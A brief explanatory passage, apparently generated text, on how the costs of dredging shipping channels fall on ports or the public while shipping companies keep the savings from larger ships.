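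Widening a channel helps every ship that uses it, but the port or the public often pays for the dredging while shipping companies keep much of the saving from larger ships. Those companies then have little reason to prefer smaller ships, even if smaller ships would cost less in total.
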